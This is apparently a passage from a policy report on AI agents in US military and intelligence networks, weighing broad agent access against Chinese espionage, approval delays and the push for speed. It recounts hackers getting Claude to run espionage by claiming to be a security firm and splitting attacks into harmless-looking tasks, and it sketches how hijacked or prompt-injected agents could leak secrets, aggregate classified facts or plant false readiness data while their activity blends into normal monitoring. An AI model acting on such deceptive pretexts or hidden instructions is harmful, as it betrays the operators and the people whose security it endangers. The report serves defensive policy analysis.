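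*WIRED*'s sources also said that Accenture staff did not treat the incident as urgent and that the company did not at first report it to the government. Contractors have 72 hours to report a cybersecurity incident, but Accenture says it met all its legal and contractual obligations. According to 凤凰网, the founder of Hunter Strategy, a Washington IT consultancy, told *WIRED* that contractors are under pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply but may lose work if they admit to a breach. Accenture has nearly $605 million in Defense Department contracts. If other companies face the same incentives, the small number of public incidents is a poor guide to how many there have been.

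### Secrets assembled from harmless pieces

Even a leak of unclassified information can reveal a secret through aggregation, the combination of items that are harmless on their own. Williams gave *WIRED* the example of hazardous materials. Their locations and the weak points of the buildings that store them may each be unclassified, but a list combining the two could greatly help an attacker.

The president's 2009 order on classified information lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that the separate items do not. But the rule works only if somebody notices the combination, and an agent with wide access can produce one in the course of other work.

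Suppose the air base is preparing a secret deployment. The parts database shows a large order of spares for thirty aircraft, a shared drive records a purchase of cold-weather clothing, the mailbox contains a message cancelling leave in March, and a contract file covers fuel deliveries to an airfield in Alaska. Almost nobody sees all four items, though hundreds of people can see one of them. The officer then asks the agent why the warehouse will be so full in February. The agent opens only files the officer has a right to open, and correctly answers that thirty aircraft are going to Alaska in March. It has written a secret on an unclassified network, and may also have saved it in its memory.

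The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of documents. A hundred documents make 4,950 pairs, and 10,000 make almost 50 million. Nearly all of those pairs are useless, and until recently the work of finding the useful ones protected many secrets. A language model can quickly search for the pairs relevant to a question, without comparing every pair. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, notes that AI makes large-scale inference across separate datasets possible, including guesses about individuals' networks and intentions. On a military network, such guesses might identify the members of a secret unit from travel and medical records.

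The Pentagon takes aggregation seriously when a foreign adversary might do it. In 2026 its independent weapons-testing office took all its public reports off the open web and put them behind a login for holders of a department access card. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports an official's explanation that foreign adversaries could use AI to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. Critics suspect the real aim was to avoid scrutiny, since Hegseth had already cut the office's staff by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%, and the law requires the office to publish its annual reports. If the stated reason is sincere, it applies at least as strongly to agents inside the network, because an agent running under a cardholder's login might be able to read the same reports, along with a great deal of material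 that was never public.

Staff may make the problem worse by what they tell an agent. Foreign Policy In Focus cites research that found people often disclose more to a conversational AI than to another person or in a questionnaire. It also says Pentagon officials have warned that a model could unintentionally produce classified information by combining unclassified information from its training data.

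Least privilege helps here, but applying it one file at a time isn't enough. Each file may pass the test on its own, so someone also has to consider what the files reveal together. One approach is to divide the data. Fortune (2026) describes systems in which the model acts as a processing engine and looks secrets up in a secure, walled-off library. An agent that can search only one library can combine only what is in it. But the agency then loses the connections between libraries, which it pays intelligence analysts to find.

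### What happened when the government shared more after 2001

The US government has faced this choice before. The 9/11 Commission found that agencies had held pieces of the plot without putting them together. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, had an American visa, and that an associate, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI did not begin looking for them until late August 2001, weeks before the attacks. In its 2004 report the commission criticised need to know for assuming that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It urged agencies to reward sharing instead.

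This is close to the best argument for giving agents broad access, since nobody can list in advance everything an agent will need to look at. The commission could also cite a real disaster, whereas the harm from over-permissioned agents is still mostly hypothetical.

Agencies did share more. The State Department, for example, made a large collection of its diplomatic cables available on SIPRNet, the military's secret network. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, used authorised access to that network to copy about 250,000 cables and nearly half a million battlefield reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. Manning gave them to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. Most of the cables had nothing to do with an analyst's work in Iraq, so in this report's terms Manning was over-permissioned.

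The damage is harder to judge. The leak embarrassed American diplomats and exposed people who had spoken to them in confidence, but Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense at the time, called the consequences for foreign policy "fairly modest". Manning's access shows how much one account could expose in a network built for sharing, but we can't conclude from it that sharing did more harm than good, because successful uses of shared intelligence rarely become public.

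The government responded mainly by making it harder to carry data away and easier to spot people who tried. The military disabled writing to discs and other removable media on most SIPRNet computers, and the State Department disconnected its cable database from the network. In 2011 President Obama signed an order setting up a task force on insider threats, and in 2012 the government issued standards that require agencies to monitor what users do on classified networks. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, still took a huge number of the agency's documents in 2013.

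The restrictions on removing data also work well on agents. An agent that can read widely but can't send anything outside its network is roughly like an analyst whose computer has no disc drive. Monitoring is less effective for agents. A person who suddenly opens 250,000 cables looks suspicious, but an agent may be designed to search a whole archive every morning, and this normal activity could hide a theft. If the agent runs under the officer's login, it is also hard to tell from the logs which of the two opened a file. Giving each agent its own identity would solve this second problem.

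It would also help to catch human spies. A disloyal officer no longer has to open thousands of files, because an agent with broad access can search them, pick out the valuable ones and summarise them on a single page. The officer could then memorise the page or photograph it with a phone, which restrictions on discs and email would not prevent.

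## What could China gain from loosely secured American agents?

If Chinese intelligence gained control of an American military agent, the agent's permissions would limit what China could take or change. Some gains would be worthless within weeks, while others could stay useful for decades.

| Possible gain | Permission China would have to abuse | How long the gain would last |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and network maps | Reading stored passwords and configuration files | Passwords until someone changes them, maps often for years |
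| Plans and readiness data | Reading operational, logistics or engineering files | Days to months for readiness, decades for weapon designs |
| Intelligence sources and methods | Searching intelligence reports or personnel records | Years or decades |
| Knowledge of how agents decide | Reading an agent's instructions, memory and logs | Until the owner changes the model or its instructions |
| Power to mislead | Writing to records, memories or summaries that others rely on | Until someone finds and removes the false material |

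Of the five powers, only the power to mislead works without a way to get information out. The other four require either an agent with permission to send data or a human spy who can read what the agent writes.

### What each gain would be worth

Stolen passwords let an intruder return without the agent. Once China has an administrator's password, tightening the agent's permissions no longer helps, and the intruder can create new accounts before anyone changes the password. Chinese hackers already collect this kind of data by other means. According to a Department of Homeland Security memo that NBC News reported on in July 2025, Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese state, spent about nine months of 2024 inside one state's Army National Guard network and took administrator credentials and network diagrams. The Accenture contractor's agent reportedly sent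 similar data to a website by accident. Few agents need to read stored passwords, so least privilege would do the most good here and interfere least with agents' work.

Readiness data goes out of date quickly, but continuing access to an agent can still make it valuable. If China copied the supply-planning agent's list today, it would learn which spare parts the air base lacks this week. If the agent runs every morning, China could get a new list each day.

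Weapon designs keep their value far longer. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers in China to steal American military aircraft data. According to prosecutors, the files included material on the F-35 fighter, which the United States expects to fly for decades. A thief with such files can copy useful features and look for weaknesses. Outsiders can't tell how much the theft helped China's own stealth fighters. An engineering agent that can search a contractor's whole design archive would save a thief much of the work of finding such files.

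The loss of intelligence sources may be the hardest to repair. *The Washington Times* (2025) reports that officials blamed poor counterintelligence at the CIA for the loss, from 2010, of all the human agents it had recruited in China. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned more than a dozen of them. An agency can replace a stolen password in minutes, but recruiting and testing a new source takes years, and the fate of earlier sources may deter potential recruits.

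Records that don't name any sources can still expose them. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, including lists of relatives and foreign contacts, and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. People can't change their relatives or fingerprints after a theft. American officials blamed China, but China's state news agency called the breach an ordinary crime. The *Washington Post* reported that the CIA withdrew officers from Beijing as a precaution. China could have compared the stolen State Department records with a list of embassy staff, and anyone missing from the records might be a spy. The hackers got in with a contractor's login. A hijacked agent with access to both the records and the staff list could steal them and compare them itself.

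Knowing how an agent decides would help China hide from it. If an agent's instructions tell it to alert an analyst when more than ten ships leave a port, China can send nine. China could also learn from the agent's logs what its users ask about. A breach that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) discovered in November 2026 shows why this would be useful. Hackers had entered an unclassified system for analysing public information, and Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said that an adversary who saw analysts' searches would get "a solid look at U.S. intelligence priorities and blind spots" (Starks, 2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*).

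The Pentagon's target of adopting new models within 30 days of release helps by limiting how long China can use what it learns about a particular model's quirks. But a new model may run on the old instructions, including the threshold of ten ships.

The power to mislead may be most useful to China if it saves it for a crisis. Volt Typhoon, another group that American agencies link to the Chinese state, seems to be saving its access in this way. The agencies said in February 2024 that the group had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years and was preparing to disrupt them in a conflict. It was hard to notice because it largely avoided malicious software and used valid accounts and the networks' own tools. An agent is also one of those tools, so an intruder using it might be hard to notice too. If China could change the readiness figures a commander sees,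 it might wait to do so until the commander was deciding whether to send ships to Taiwan.

### China's recent record against American networks

China's hackers have repeatedly broken into important American networks. One group, Salt Typhoon, entered at least nine telecommunications companies, according to the White House in late 2024, and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* also lists breaches at Microsoft and the State Department, and argues that China could target AI systems intended for American defence.

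In August 2026 the Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that American officials said a state-sponsored group called QTFY had created and operated the platforms. The alleged targets included NASA, the Senate and the Federal Reserve, according to *China hits back at US ‘state-sponsored’ cyberattack allegations* (The News International, 2026).

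In the latest case, the attackers used AI. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report of 4 December. Officials now think hackers tied to China were most likely behind several recent breaches, including the one at the CIA and ODNI. Some officials and experts also think the hackers probably hit the Agriculture Department and the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database.

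The hackers used Artex, a tool that a Chinese engineer had released that summer for cyberdefence. It uses AI agents to automate steps that once required a person, and typically hits a target with many attacks on known flaws that the owner hasn't fixed. According to an FBI advisory that Constantin cites, Artex has no model of its own and uses outside ones. Joe Lin, the head of an American offensive hacking company, said that Artex's users gain speed but lose stealth and depth.

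Artex supports the claim that capable adversaries are trying, but the published accounts don't describe anyone hijacking an American agent. It was also unclear how significant the breaches were. The Reuters report *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (AsiaOne, 2026) calls the CIA and FBI networks "sensitive", but a source told Starks that the breach at the CIA and ODNI did not involve classified networks or information.

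The breaches also suggest that China may not need to hijack agents yet. If an intelligence service can break into a government system through a known flaw in ordinary software, it has little reason to design a hidden instruction for an agent it can't see. That could change as agencies fix their software and give agents more to do.

The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of 18 March 2026, quoted in The Cipher Brief, calls Beijing "the most capable competitor" in AI and reports that it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. That general ambition isn't evidence of a plan to take over American agents. CSET summarises an article that makes a more relevant claim, that Russia and China have optimised offensive intelligence "to defeat opponent AI programs", but the summary gives nothing to support it.

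*Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. AI companies are obvious targets, though the evidence about their defences is incomplete. Recent security reviews rated Anthropic and OpenAI poorly, but Anthropic told Reuters that RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's systems.

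China denies the hacking. After the August seizures, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said the American statement lacked evidence and reversed the facts, according to the state-run Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026). Lin called the United States the world's biggest hacking empire and accused the NSA of attacking China's National Time Service Center. The United States does spy on China, but that has no bearing on whether China ran the two platforms. The American attributions also deserve some caution, because officials rarely publish all the evidence behind them and qualified the Artex attribution with "most likely".

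### The espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025

The best-known account of Chinese spies using an AI agent is Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company said that in September 2025 it detected a group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

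The hackers chose the targets and built software that gave Claude tools for breaking into them. They told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was testing defences, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The hackers succeeded in a few cases.

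Claude also sometimes invented passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, so the hackers had to check its results. A spy who used a hijacked military agent might have to do the same.

Outside experts questioned the report. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses, that defenders normally use to check whether the same attackers have targeted them. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than other users could. Others noted that the hackers mostly used existing open-source tools, and considered a few successes in about 30 attempts unimpressive.

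The doubts about novelty were reasonable in 2025 but matter less now that Artex has spread. The evidence for both the attribution and the 80% to 90% figure still comes from the company that sells the model.

The hackers in the campaign used Claude through accounts they controlled, so they could give it orders directly and see its replies. To take over an American military agent, they would have to hide their orders in something it reads. But they got Claude to do harmful work by lying about the job, and a convincing prompt injection relies on much the same skill.

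### Has China taken over an American military or intelligence agent?

As of early December 2026, no public report shows that China has gained anything from loosely secured American agents. Critics who say these agents could feed Chinese intelligence therefore rely on tests that show what is possible and on China's record with other kinds of attack.

This silence is hard to interpret because the government might classify such a takeover. The owner might also not know about it, since a hijacked agent can leave a mail log that looks normal. Even when a problem is obvious, outsiders may not be able to tell what caused it. In November 2026, the NSA's classified communications network, NSANet, went down. *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported no immediate sign of a cyberattack and a possible link to software upgrades. A week later, Starks listed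 an intrusion at the NSA among recent breaches but did not make clear whether it was connected to the outage.

The silence is still weak evidence that a takeover hasn't happened, and its strength depends on how likely a takeover would be to become public. Suppose someone starts with a 20% estimate that China has taken over at least one American agent. If a takeover would have had an even chance of becoming public by now, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 11%. If the chance was only 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. These starting figures are invented, but the same reasoning makes silence about GenAI.mil more reassuring than silence about the classified networks, because hundreds of thousands of people use GenAI.mil and breaches of unclassified systems often reach the press.

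Secrecy doesn't entitle critics to count unreported incidents as evidence, but officials who say the programme is safe can't expect outsiders to believe them without evidence. The department could help by publishing how many of its own testers' prompt injections have succeeded, without naming the systems.

### Would the networks contain a hijacked agent?

A hijacked agent gives an intruder a foothold, and the harm then depends partly on how well the surrounding systems are defended. At a Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, and used it to argue for mandatory testing of advanced models before release.

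KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reports that an anonymous American official confirmed part of this to the Associated Press. Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies on a test in which Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. But the official said this didn't mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

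Social media posts turned the story into a false claim that AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* describes the exercise as an internal test in which the NSA reportedly used Mythos to probe its own classified networks. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, said it would be a mistake to take Warner's words literally. Joshi thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and regretted not adding caveats.

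More than 100 security experts and executives also played down the model's importance, telling the government in a letter that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were asking the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, so they had a reason to make the models sound less exceptional. Their point is also little reassurance about the networks, because if other models, including open-source ones, can find the same flaws, more adversaries can too.

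Neither Warner nor the official specified whether the testers started Mythos inside or outside a classified network. If they gave it an account inside, the result concerns how far an intruder can spread. If it started outside, it would have had to cross the separation between networks, which would be much more serious. The first seems more likely to me.

Even the cautious version is a problem for anyone relying on permissions alone, because permissions hold only if the software that enforces them has no serious flaws. The supply-planning agent with its own narrow account is still fairly safe, because its only tool looks up parts and gives an intruder no way to run an attack. But an adversary who hijacked an agent that can write and run code could try to use the American model's own hacking skill to break out of the agent's account from inside the network, although the model might refuse.

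*Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), by the security research company IANS, recommends that organisations strengthen segmentation, isolation and detection now while they plan longer-term upgrades. Segmentation divides a network into parts so an intruder in one can't easily reach the rest. It would also limit what a hijacked agent could reach if its permission controls failed.

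### Does China have the same problem?

China is adopting military AI too, and its agents would face the same attacks. The Cipher Brief describes autonomous drone programmes, work on swarms and close ties between civilian AI companies and the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Citing the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, it also says the PLA has used DeepSeek to modernise its military healthcare. Reuters reported in October 2025 that DeepSeek's models also appeared in PLA tenders. Little of this reporting concerns agents with access to files and email, and nobody outside China has a reliable count of such agents there.

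Chinese officials have recognised the danger at home. In August 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned the public about data poisoning and said that even a tiny share of false text in training data could make a model's output more harmful. The authorities responded to agents more directly in 2026, after the free agent OpenClaw became popular. OpenClaw is a good example of over-permissioning because it runs on a user's own computer and can use their files and accounts. China's industry ministry warned in February about poorly secured copies, and a national cybersecurity centre warned in March about prompt injection. Bloomberg reported in March that state agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, had told staff not to install OpenClaw on office computers.

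At about the same time, some Chinese local governments were offering subsidies to businesses that built on OpenClaw. Beijing seems to want rapid adoption in the economy and tighter control in government offices. It is unclear whether the PLA follows the same rule, or how well staff obey it. Moonshot and DeepSeek reportedly forwarded material to Claude, including surveillance data from a customer with probable military ties, which suggests that sensitive Chinese information leaks through AI services too.

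China's agents may be easier to attack than American ones in one respect. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so American intelligence can download a model and practise injections on it unnoticed. Chinese hackers can't do this with most leading American models. However, a private military version could behave differently, and Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that outsiders have limited visibility into the models China doesn't publish.

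Although both countries' agents share this weakness, their losses don't cancel out, because if China steals the name of an American source, the United States can't get that source back by stealing a Chinese plan. The side that connects its agents to more valuable data also has more to lose, so giving agents as much access as a rival does could be a mistake even if the rival is ahead. If China is restricting agents in sensitive offices, the United States can spend some time securing its own without falling behind. That depends on how strictly China applies its restrictions to the PLA, which nobody has shown publicly.

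## Why do proponents of speed think delay is the greater danger?

Supporters of faster adoption doubt that the United States has time to spare, even if China is restricting agents in some of its offices. They argue that a military that waits may never catch up, and that slow security checks also do harm. Some would accept weaker security for speed, while others think better security is the quickest way to get agents into wide use.

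### Can a late starter catch up?

Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) makes the boldest case for moving first. It predicts that the first nation to build agents fully into military decision-making will shape the 21st century, and compares the advantage to making three moves in chess for every one the opponent makes. Scale sells such systems, including Thunderforge, a planning tool it is building under a Pentagon contract, so it would profit if the Pentagon took its advice.

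Proponents of speed have a real argument beyond the sales pitch, which is that a military can't buy experience with AI agents. An agent that proposes war plans is of little use until planners learn which proposals to trust and commanders get used to working with it. Each exercise exposes faults, and fixing them makes the next exercise more useful. A military that starts two years late is therefore two years behind in this practice.

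America's lead in AI models offers little protection. The Cipher Brief cites estimates that the lead is three to seven months and points out that armed forces need years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official now at the security company Binary Defense, told the site that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to things like speed of deployment and access to operational data.

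*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) offers a historical parallel. In 1790 Europe and India each produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods, and China about a third. By 1900, after the industrial revolution, Europe produced 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. Early adopters can evidently pull far ahead, but this shift took more than a century and transformed whole economies, so it is weak evidence about the effect of waiting a few months to connect an agent to a mailbox.

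Latecomers can also copy. Scale concedes this, calling AI a "cautionary tale" about the limits of moving first, because Chinese language models now nearly match the earlier American ones. Proponents can reply that models are easier to copy than an army's habits. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives them some support by warning that once a major war begins it may be too late to reorganise around AI. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American troops urgently asked for mine-resistant vehicles, and delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths.

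But an early start helps only if the organisation learns from it. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes the Army's attempt, begun in 2014, to pair Apache helicopters with an ageing drone called the Shadow. The pairing didn't make units more effective, and some left their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Army kept the programme going until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion partly for sticking with the pairing. The Pentagon could just as easily spend a decade practising the wrong way to use agents, especially if funding depends on how heavily staff use them.

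Faster work doesn't necessarily win wars. An official cited by Steckler said that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran, but Steckler judges that this did not bring strategic success.

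The head-start argument is a good reason to begin practising now, but practising doesn't require broad permissions. The logistics officer at the air base can learn a lot about working with the supply-planning agent even if the agent can read only the parts database.

### How slow are the checks?

Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, told industry executives in April 2025 that she was "blowing up" authorizations to operate and the risk management rules behind them. "They're stupid. They're archaic," she said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Acting Pentagon CIO Signing Off on New, Faster Cyber Rules for Contractors*.

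Estimates of how long approval takes vary widely. FedTech (2025) cites a playbook from a technology research centre, which gives six months to three years for a first ATO, with the delay sometimes costing more than $1.5 million per system. MeriTalk reports that an Agriculture Department official put the federal average at 210 days and said the department had cut some approvals to two months. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a study for CSET, looked for baseline figures in public and internal government sources and found none for the whole process or any stage of it. People also measure approval time from different start and end points. Approval often seems to take many months, but nobody can say with much confidence how many a particular reform would save.

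Critics of the Pentagon's software approval process object to more than the delay. Hunt (2025), *The Pentagon’s software approval process is broken. Here’s how to fix it*, calls it a "procedural obstacle course" built on sound principles. Hannah Hunt has taken software through the process in the Air Force, Army and Marine Corps. Carroll goes further, arguing that the process often fails to provide security. Few assessors understand the technology, the threats to it, the mission and the rules, so they check paperwork instead, which Carroll calls "compliance theater". Their assessment also describes the system at a single moment, although the system and the threats keep changing.

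The ATO process also delays repairs. A former intelligence officer told Carroll that critical fixes for known faults were "sitting on the shelf" until they could go through it. The officer "firmly believed" that software was the reason a group of civilians had died. That is the officer's opinion rather than an investigation's finding, but delaying fixes can prolong the risk that the process is meant to reduce.

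Some of the delay comes from misunderstanding what an ATO covers. David Raley of the Marine Corps blames teams that expect one to cover an application wherever it runs, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Misunderstood ATOs Are Costing Agencies Time, Money*. Approving the supply-planning software once, for use anywhere, would save months, but only by not checking what the agent can access.

Arrington's proposed replacement, the Software Fast Track, would use AI tools to examine outside evidence about a vendor's security. She told DefenseScoop (2025) that the Pentagon should be "accepting as much as possible and looking at it rapidly". Carroll prefers continuous red teaming, with AI making the attacks. I find Carroll's version more convincing, because an attack tests how the system behaves, whereas a vendor's evidence may only show how it was meant to behave. Carroll would still keep the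 initial assessment, because fining a contractor after a leak won't get the secrets back.

Even a tool for speeding up approvals can be over-permissioned. Carroll suggests an agent that would collect security assessments from across the government so that officials could reuse them. This would also put every system's weaknesses in one place, making the collection valuable to spies. Carroll therefore wants to try the agent on low-impact unclassified systems first and permanently ban its use for nuclear command and control.

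### Would looser checks make the military much faster?

Carroll calls the ATO, the security approval for software, the primary barrier between the military and the best American technology. Steckler lists eight barriers: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight. Security approval isn't listed separately, though it overlaps with bureaucracy and testing.

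Steckler's examples show how much delay can remain after approval. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The update was ready, but the crew lacked the training and doctrine to rely on it. The Army took twelve years to replace a fitness test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run.

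Others who want faster adoption also attribute delay to factors other than security. Scale describes the main constraint as "cultural and organizational", and adds that turning a pilot into a permanent, funded programme takes two years or more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* criticises a reorganisation that moved the department's AI leadership into its research office, where new projects would have to go through the slow normal budget process. The Cipher Brief reports that funding did not follow the announcement of Hegseth's January strategy.

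Carroll and Steckler disagree partly because Steckler writes mainly about autonomous drones, which need factories, batteries and trained crews, while agents need none of these. Steckler accepts that software is simpler to build and spread, so approval probably accounts for more of the delay with agents than with drones. Even so, the checks have not prevented rapid growth, at least on the unclassified network. Staff built more than 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, which had an ATO, within five weeks of getting the tool.

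Suppose a new tool takes three years to go from first pilot to routine use, and approval accounts for 210 days of that. Abolishing approval would save less than a fifth of the time. It would save even less if staff could have trained on the tool while they waited for approval.

Loosening checks can slow adoption, because troops abandon equipment that fails. The Biden administration's Replicator programme bought Switchblade drones quickly by Pentagon standards, but Steckler says limited early testing left the drone unprepared for the electronic jamming it met in Ukraine. In *AI on the Frontline*, a memo for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, Kreps (2025) finds that AI already sometimes reaches the battlefield within months, before training and doctrine have adapted. Kreps cites the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 civilians. Investigators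 found that the ship's Aegis system had worked as designed but the crew had misread its signals under stress. Kreps concludes that speed is necessary for an advantage but not sufficient.

A year of pointless paperwork would still be unjustified. But if Steckler and Kreps are right, weakening security checks would save less time than critics of those checks expect, because the military would still need time to train people and change how they work.

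### What can an agent do without data?

Proponents also want to remove limits on the data agents can access. Scale gives the example of a carrier strike group in a crowded strait at night. Tankers are reporting out-of-date positions, fishing boats have stopped transmitting theirs, drones are flying just above the waves, and an intercepted message hints at a missile launch inland. With alerts on every console, the crew could easily miss the real threat. An agent with access to all of these sources might connect the message with the drones, while an agent limited to radar could not. Scale says that combat power will come from giving agents real-time access to "as much operational and historical data as possible".

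In *AI Is Already at War* (2023), an essay later filed as a Senate statement, former Pentagon policy chief Michèle Flournoy writes that AI helped American analysts predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine months in advance, which let Washington warn the world. Flournoy has advised two companies that sell military AI, and the essay doesn't separate AI's contribution from the analysts' own. Still, the failure to connect what the CIA and FBI knew before September 2001 shows that withholding information can lead to deaths too. Pentagon leaders take a similar view of secrecy today. According to Lawrence, the memo behind the Pentagon's AI classification pilot describes outdated procedures as "endangering" the department's mission.

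Scale's security advice is hard to reconcile with giving agents as much data as possible. Scale warns that adversaries could hijack agents with hidden instructions, poison their data or make them leak secrets, and it recommends least privilege. That means giving an agent only the data its task requires, which is less than the maximum unless the task requires everything. The agent in the strait needs data from many sensors, but not the crew's medical records. Scale's answer is that the department should develop new network security protocols for agents, which means agents would get the access before the protection was ready.

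Something other than permissions may be keeping data from agents. Steckler quotes an Army AI project manager who said in 2024 that the Army's data was "spread out all over the place" and unlabelled. The technology chief of a Navy AI task force said the Navy was capturing only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produce. Waiving security rules would not give agents data that was never captured. Proponents can fairly answer that modern models handle messy files better, and that the data catalogues Hegseth ordered should help with the rest.

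### Finding the flaws first

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, argues that AI is also the best protection against AI. In May 2026 the Pentagon was evaluating Anthropic's Mythos model for finding and patching software flaws, even though the government had labelled the company a national security risk. Michael wanted to use such models to fix flaws in government systems and in those of rural hospitals and wastewater plants before adversaries gained similar tools, according to Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it’s giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers*.

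The flaws already exist, whether or not the Pentagon looks for them. As models improve, flaws become easier for everyone to find, so defenders need to close them before attackers use them. If a government takes a year to decide whether to use the tool, attackers have that year to exploit the flaws. The recent Artex breaches strengthen Michael's case because Artex mostly exploits known flaws. They also suggest that defenders must patch flaws quickly as well as find them. If an agent writes a patch in an hour but approval takes six months, attackers can still use the flaw during that time.

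Jackson Reed, the founder of the AI start-up Barding Defense, thinks patching won't be enough. He expects criminals to behave more like state spies, who stay inside a network, move from one system to another and alter data. Reed told Defense One that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could find and repair flaws but missed that kind of movement. He has a commercial interest in this claim because he is developing a product to detect such movement, and several newer models have come out since. But his basic point holds, because patching a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside the network. A patch to ordinary software doesn't stop prompt injection either.

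Patching agents also carry risk, as the "Friendly Fire" demonstration showed. An adversary who hijacked an agent with permission to change software on thousands of machines could do enormous damage. The department can reduce this danger by having the agent look for flaws in a separate copy of the software and send each repair for testing before anyone installs it.

I think Michael's argument is the best one for moving fast, because the benefit is large and the agent doesn't need to read secrets to deliver it. That also means the argument doesn't support connecting agents to intelligence archives or commanders' mailboxes. Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Michael has also called the weaponisation of models concerning and thinks their developers should protect them against misuse.

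### Staff who won't wait

If official tools are poor, people will use unofficial ones. Michael says agents on GenAI.mil have cut some tasks from two weeks to three hours. He gives no data, but anyone who expects to save even a few days will be tempted to use a personal account if their office offers nothing comparable. The contractor who reportedly connected a personal Claude account to a Pentagon system may have done so for this reason.

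Kreps calls it "shadow" use when a unit adapts a commercial or open-source tool without going through official channels and nobody checks its security. The tool may help straight away, but commanders can't tell what data it exposes or how it influences their staff's work. American soldiers did something similar in the 1990s when they started using consumer GPS receivers.

Such habits can become dangerous. Ukrainian soldiers began coordinating over WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were easy to use. Even with encryption, the apps leaked information about who was communicating and when, and a captured phone could expose more. In September 2024, Ukraine's government banned Telegram on state-issued devices and warned that Russia could use the app to track movements and adjust missile strikes.

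Kreps recommends giving staff secure, vetted tools for common tasks and training them in the risks of public ones. This is a sensible argument for speed, though she gives no figures for how common unofficial use of AI is. The need is less urgent for unclassified work than it was in 2025, because GenAI.mil now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok.

The argument depends on the vetting, however. If the department rushes out an official agent without checking it, staff get an insecure tool with the Pentagon's approval, which could be worse than the unofficial one. When the logistics officer pastes a delivery schedule into a personal chatbot, the company behind it receives one schedule. An official agent running under the officer's full login can reach the mailbox, the contract files and the shared drives, so it is safer only if its better security makes up for its greater access.

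### Does China accept fewer constraints?

Flournoy warns that China "may not be bound by the same ethical constraints" as the United States, particularly on fully autonomous weapons. Beijing can also direct civilian companies and researchers to help its military, whereas American officials have to persuade companies and get money from Congress. According to The Cipher Brief, China could put its tech sector to work for its military tomorrow, while the United States would have to pass a bill first.

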